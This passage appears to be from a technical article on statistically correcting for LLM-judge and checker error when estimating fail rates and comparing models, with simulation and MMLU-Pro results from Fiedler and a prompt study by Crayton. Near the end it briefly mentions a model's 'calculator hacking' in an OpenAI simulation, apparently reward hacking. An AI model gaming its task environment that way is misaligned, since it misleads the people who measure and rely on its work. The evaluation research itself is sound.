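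Chen and colleagues did not compare these results with estimates from the labels alone. A tenth of each data set is only 41 to 49 labels, which by the usual approximation would give an interval at most 0.26 wide. The judges, whose J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, therefore seem to have added nothing here.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPI++ intervals always improve on those from labels alone only when there are many labels, although Angelopoulos and colleagues claim the improvement without that condition. A small sample has to supply both the average and λ, and a bad estimate of λ adds error. For data that follow a bell curve, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between judge and labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. That threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.07 for 200. The threshold for pass-or-fail data is more complicated, but at a fail rate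 of 8%, 20 labels contain fewer than two failures on average, which is too few to expect a reliable λ.

Mani and colleagues also found that calculating λ and applying it to the same labels tends to make the intervals too narrow. They recommend splitting the labels in half, calculating λ on one half and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results.

PPI++ also needs labelled and unlabelled replies from the same population, so developers can't use a calibration set they have filled with extra failures unless they reweight it. With 50 failures among 200 labels, unweighted PPI++ would put the order assistant's true 8% fail rate at about 15%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 8%, because it measures the detection rate only among failures and the false-alarm rate only among acceptable replies. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. But it also gives the wrong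 rate if the team found its extra failures only among flagged replies.

### One calibration set for two systems

Developers testing an intervention would like to label outputs from the unchanged system once and use the resulting checker error rates for every new version. The estimated effect is then the difference between the reported fail rates, divided by J.

Using one set of calibration labels for both versions gives a narrower interval than calibrating each separately. With 1,000 replies before the intervention, 1,000 after it and 200 shared labels, the order assistant's estimated improvement is 4 ± 3.9 percentage points. Separate calibration, with 200 labels per version, gives 4 ± 8.9. But the narrower interval is valid only if the checker's error rates are the same for both versions. If the false-alarm rate rises to 0.15 after the intervention and the team scores 10,000 replies per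 version, shared calibration gives an estimated rise in the fail rate of 2 ± 1.3 points. That interval excludes zero even though the fail rate actually fell.

Fiedler tested shared calibration in simulations where the true accuracy of two models differed by 5 points and the judge was equally good at recognising correct and incorrect answers. In one set of runs, the judge's J varied but always differed by 0.05 between the two models. Even at moderate values of J, the 95% intervals from shared Rogan-Gladen correction contained the truth too rarely, and the bias was worse at low values. The other set fixed J at 0.3 on one model and raised it on the other. By the time the gap reached 0.3, shared correction had a larger error than the raw judge scores, and its intervals contained the truth less often. PPI++ used separate labels for each model, and its intervals contained the truth close to 95%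 of the time as J fell. That rate also remained fairly stable as the gap grew.

Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each question and the model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key supplied the reference labels, so Fiedler knew the true difference between the models. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

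For the shared correction, Fiedler used labels for Qwen only, as if Qwen were the existing model and Gemma an unlabelled challenger. A developer who reuses the baseline's calibration after an intervention is in the same position. But the judges did not treat the models alike:

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 | −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) |
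| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 | −0.347 (−0.505 to −0.190) |
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 | −0.119 (−0.253 to 0.016) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 | −0.030 (−0.140 to 0.082) |

Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen in biology. These are the estimates of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
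|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, as many labels as shared calibration | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

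The raw scores already differed in the wrong direction, and shared calibration enlarged the error. Mistral Large wrongly rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct biology answers but 1% of Qwen's. The shared correction assumed a false-alarm rate of 1% for both, so it counted Gemma's false alarms as real failures and then divided by a J of 0.38. It estimated Gemma's accuracy at 24.4%, while the true accuracy was 76.6%.

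Switching from Rogan-Gladen to PPI++ does not help if the calibration is still shared. Fiedler proves that PPI++ with labels from another model is unbiased only when λ is 1/J, which makes it identical to Rogan-Gladen. With separate labels for each model, λ moves towards zero when the judge is useless, and the estimate falls back on the labels. With shared labels, λ has to be 1/J, so the judge's scores get more weight the worse the judge is.

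Separate calibration avoided the confident wrong answer but did not produce a good one. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were about 100 points wide. PPI++ got the direction right but estimated Gemma's advantage at about three times its true size, and doubling the number of labels narrowed the intervals until both excluded the true value. One possible reason is that the calibration questions were unrepresentative. PPI++ gives little weight to a judge this weak, so anything unusual about the labelled third affects the result almost directly.

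The maths results show the risk of relying on J as a check. Both intervals for the difference in J included zero, which might have reassured a developer. Yet shared calibration put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen with one judge and 5.7 points behind with the other, and both intervals excluded zero, when Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead. With Mistral Large as the judge, the false-alarm rates clearly differed, at 11.3% for Gemma and 5.3% for Qwen (95% interval for the gap, 2.1 to 9.9 points). J is harder to estimate because it also includes the detection rate, which is estimated from the incorrect answers, and there were far fewer of those. Developers should therefore compare both error rates as well as J.

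In maths, PPI++ gave estimates within about 1.2 points of the truth, and its intervals contained the true value. Fiedler also tested law and engineering, where PPI++ was again the most dependable method.

On the law questions, the raw comparison was right by luck. The judge, Mistral Large, overstated each model's accuracy by 39 points, so the two errors nearly cancelled, and the measured difference was 2.5 points when the true difference was 2.6. On the engineering questions, the same judge's scores gave a difference of 9.3 points, and shared calibration increased it to 20.8, when the true difference was 1.2.

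Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J for each model and the difference in J between models, with intervals, and make weaker claims when these results are poor. Choosing whichever method gives the most attractive estimate would defeat the purpose of correcting for checker error.

### Labels before and after an intervention

Developers need labels for outputs from both the baseline system and the changed one, because they cannot tell from the baseline labels alone whether the checker treats the two systems alike. They can reuse the baseline labels for several interventions as long as the checker, the baseline system and the traffic stay the same. They need new labels for each intervention that might affect the checker's errors.

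With 200 random labels per version and many scored replies, PPI++ would estimate the order assistant's four-point improvement to within about ±3.9 points, just enough to exclude zero. Halving that margin would take about 800 labels per version. Having both versions answer the same requests can reduce the number of labels needed, since hard requests tend to be hard for both.

Much smaller calibration sets give estimates too imprecise to be useful. Crayton used 48 labels per prompt to correct a comparison between a neutral prompt and one that insisted an invented entity existed. Before correction, the checker's results showed an increase in unsupported claims of 11.3 percentage points. Correcting each prompt's rate separately reduced the estimate to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Labelling all 300 matched pairs directly gave 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8.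 Crayton recommends labelling matched outputs first to check the direction of the effect, and adding calibration labels only if a correction is still needed.

Developers can sometimes reuse old labels when an intervention changes only the mix of outputs. Take the earlier checker that caught every single-item failure but only half the multi-item ones, and so reported a fall from 6% to 5.5% when the true rate rose from 8% to 9%. Correcting with the old overall detection rate of 75% gives 8% before and 7.3% after, which still points the wrong way. Correcting each kind of order separately gives the right answers:

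- Before the change, the checker flags 40 single-item and 20 multi-item failures per 1,000 replies. These correct to 40 and 40, or 8%.
- Afterwards it flags 20 and 35, which correct to 20 and 70, or 9%.

Lee and colleagues suggest the same approach for judges whose accuracy varies with answer length. It works only if developers have identified the feature that affects the checker and have enough labels for each group.

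### Errors that correction cannot repair

These methods estimate how many of the harness's outputs are failures. If those outputs differ from the ones in production, even a perfect correction gives only the harness's fail rate. The order assistant's checker made no mistakes, but the fail rate was inflated because the developers tested too many multi-item orders. They could fix this only by changing or reweighting the requests.

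The same applies to a faulty environment. Even if experts had labelled every reply in OpenAI's simulation correctly, they would not have found the missing cases of calculator hacking, because the model had not produced them.

Correcting for checker error also does not make a comparison valid when the conditions measure different things. One of Crayton's prompts allowed the model to answer hypothetically, as if an invented film were real. The checker and the reference labels gave similar differences between this prompt and one that appealed to authority (22.9 and 25.0 points). Crayton still did not treat either difference as an effect of pressure, because inventing details was a reasonable response to the hypothetical prompt but not to the other.

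Wrong reference labels are the hardest error to notice, because the correction assumes they are right. If the order assistant's developers use the validator's verdicts as reference labels, every method described here will converge on the validator's 8% instead of the experts' 9%, and more labels will only make the wrong figure more precise. A few wrong labels can also outweigh a small effect. Changing seven of 600 reference labels would have erased the 2.3-point difference that Crayton found between the confident and neutral prompts. A second language model disagreed with the one that supplied the labels on 4.75% of all the labels in that audit.
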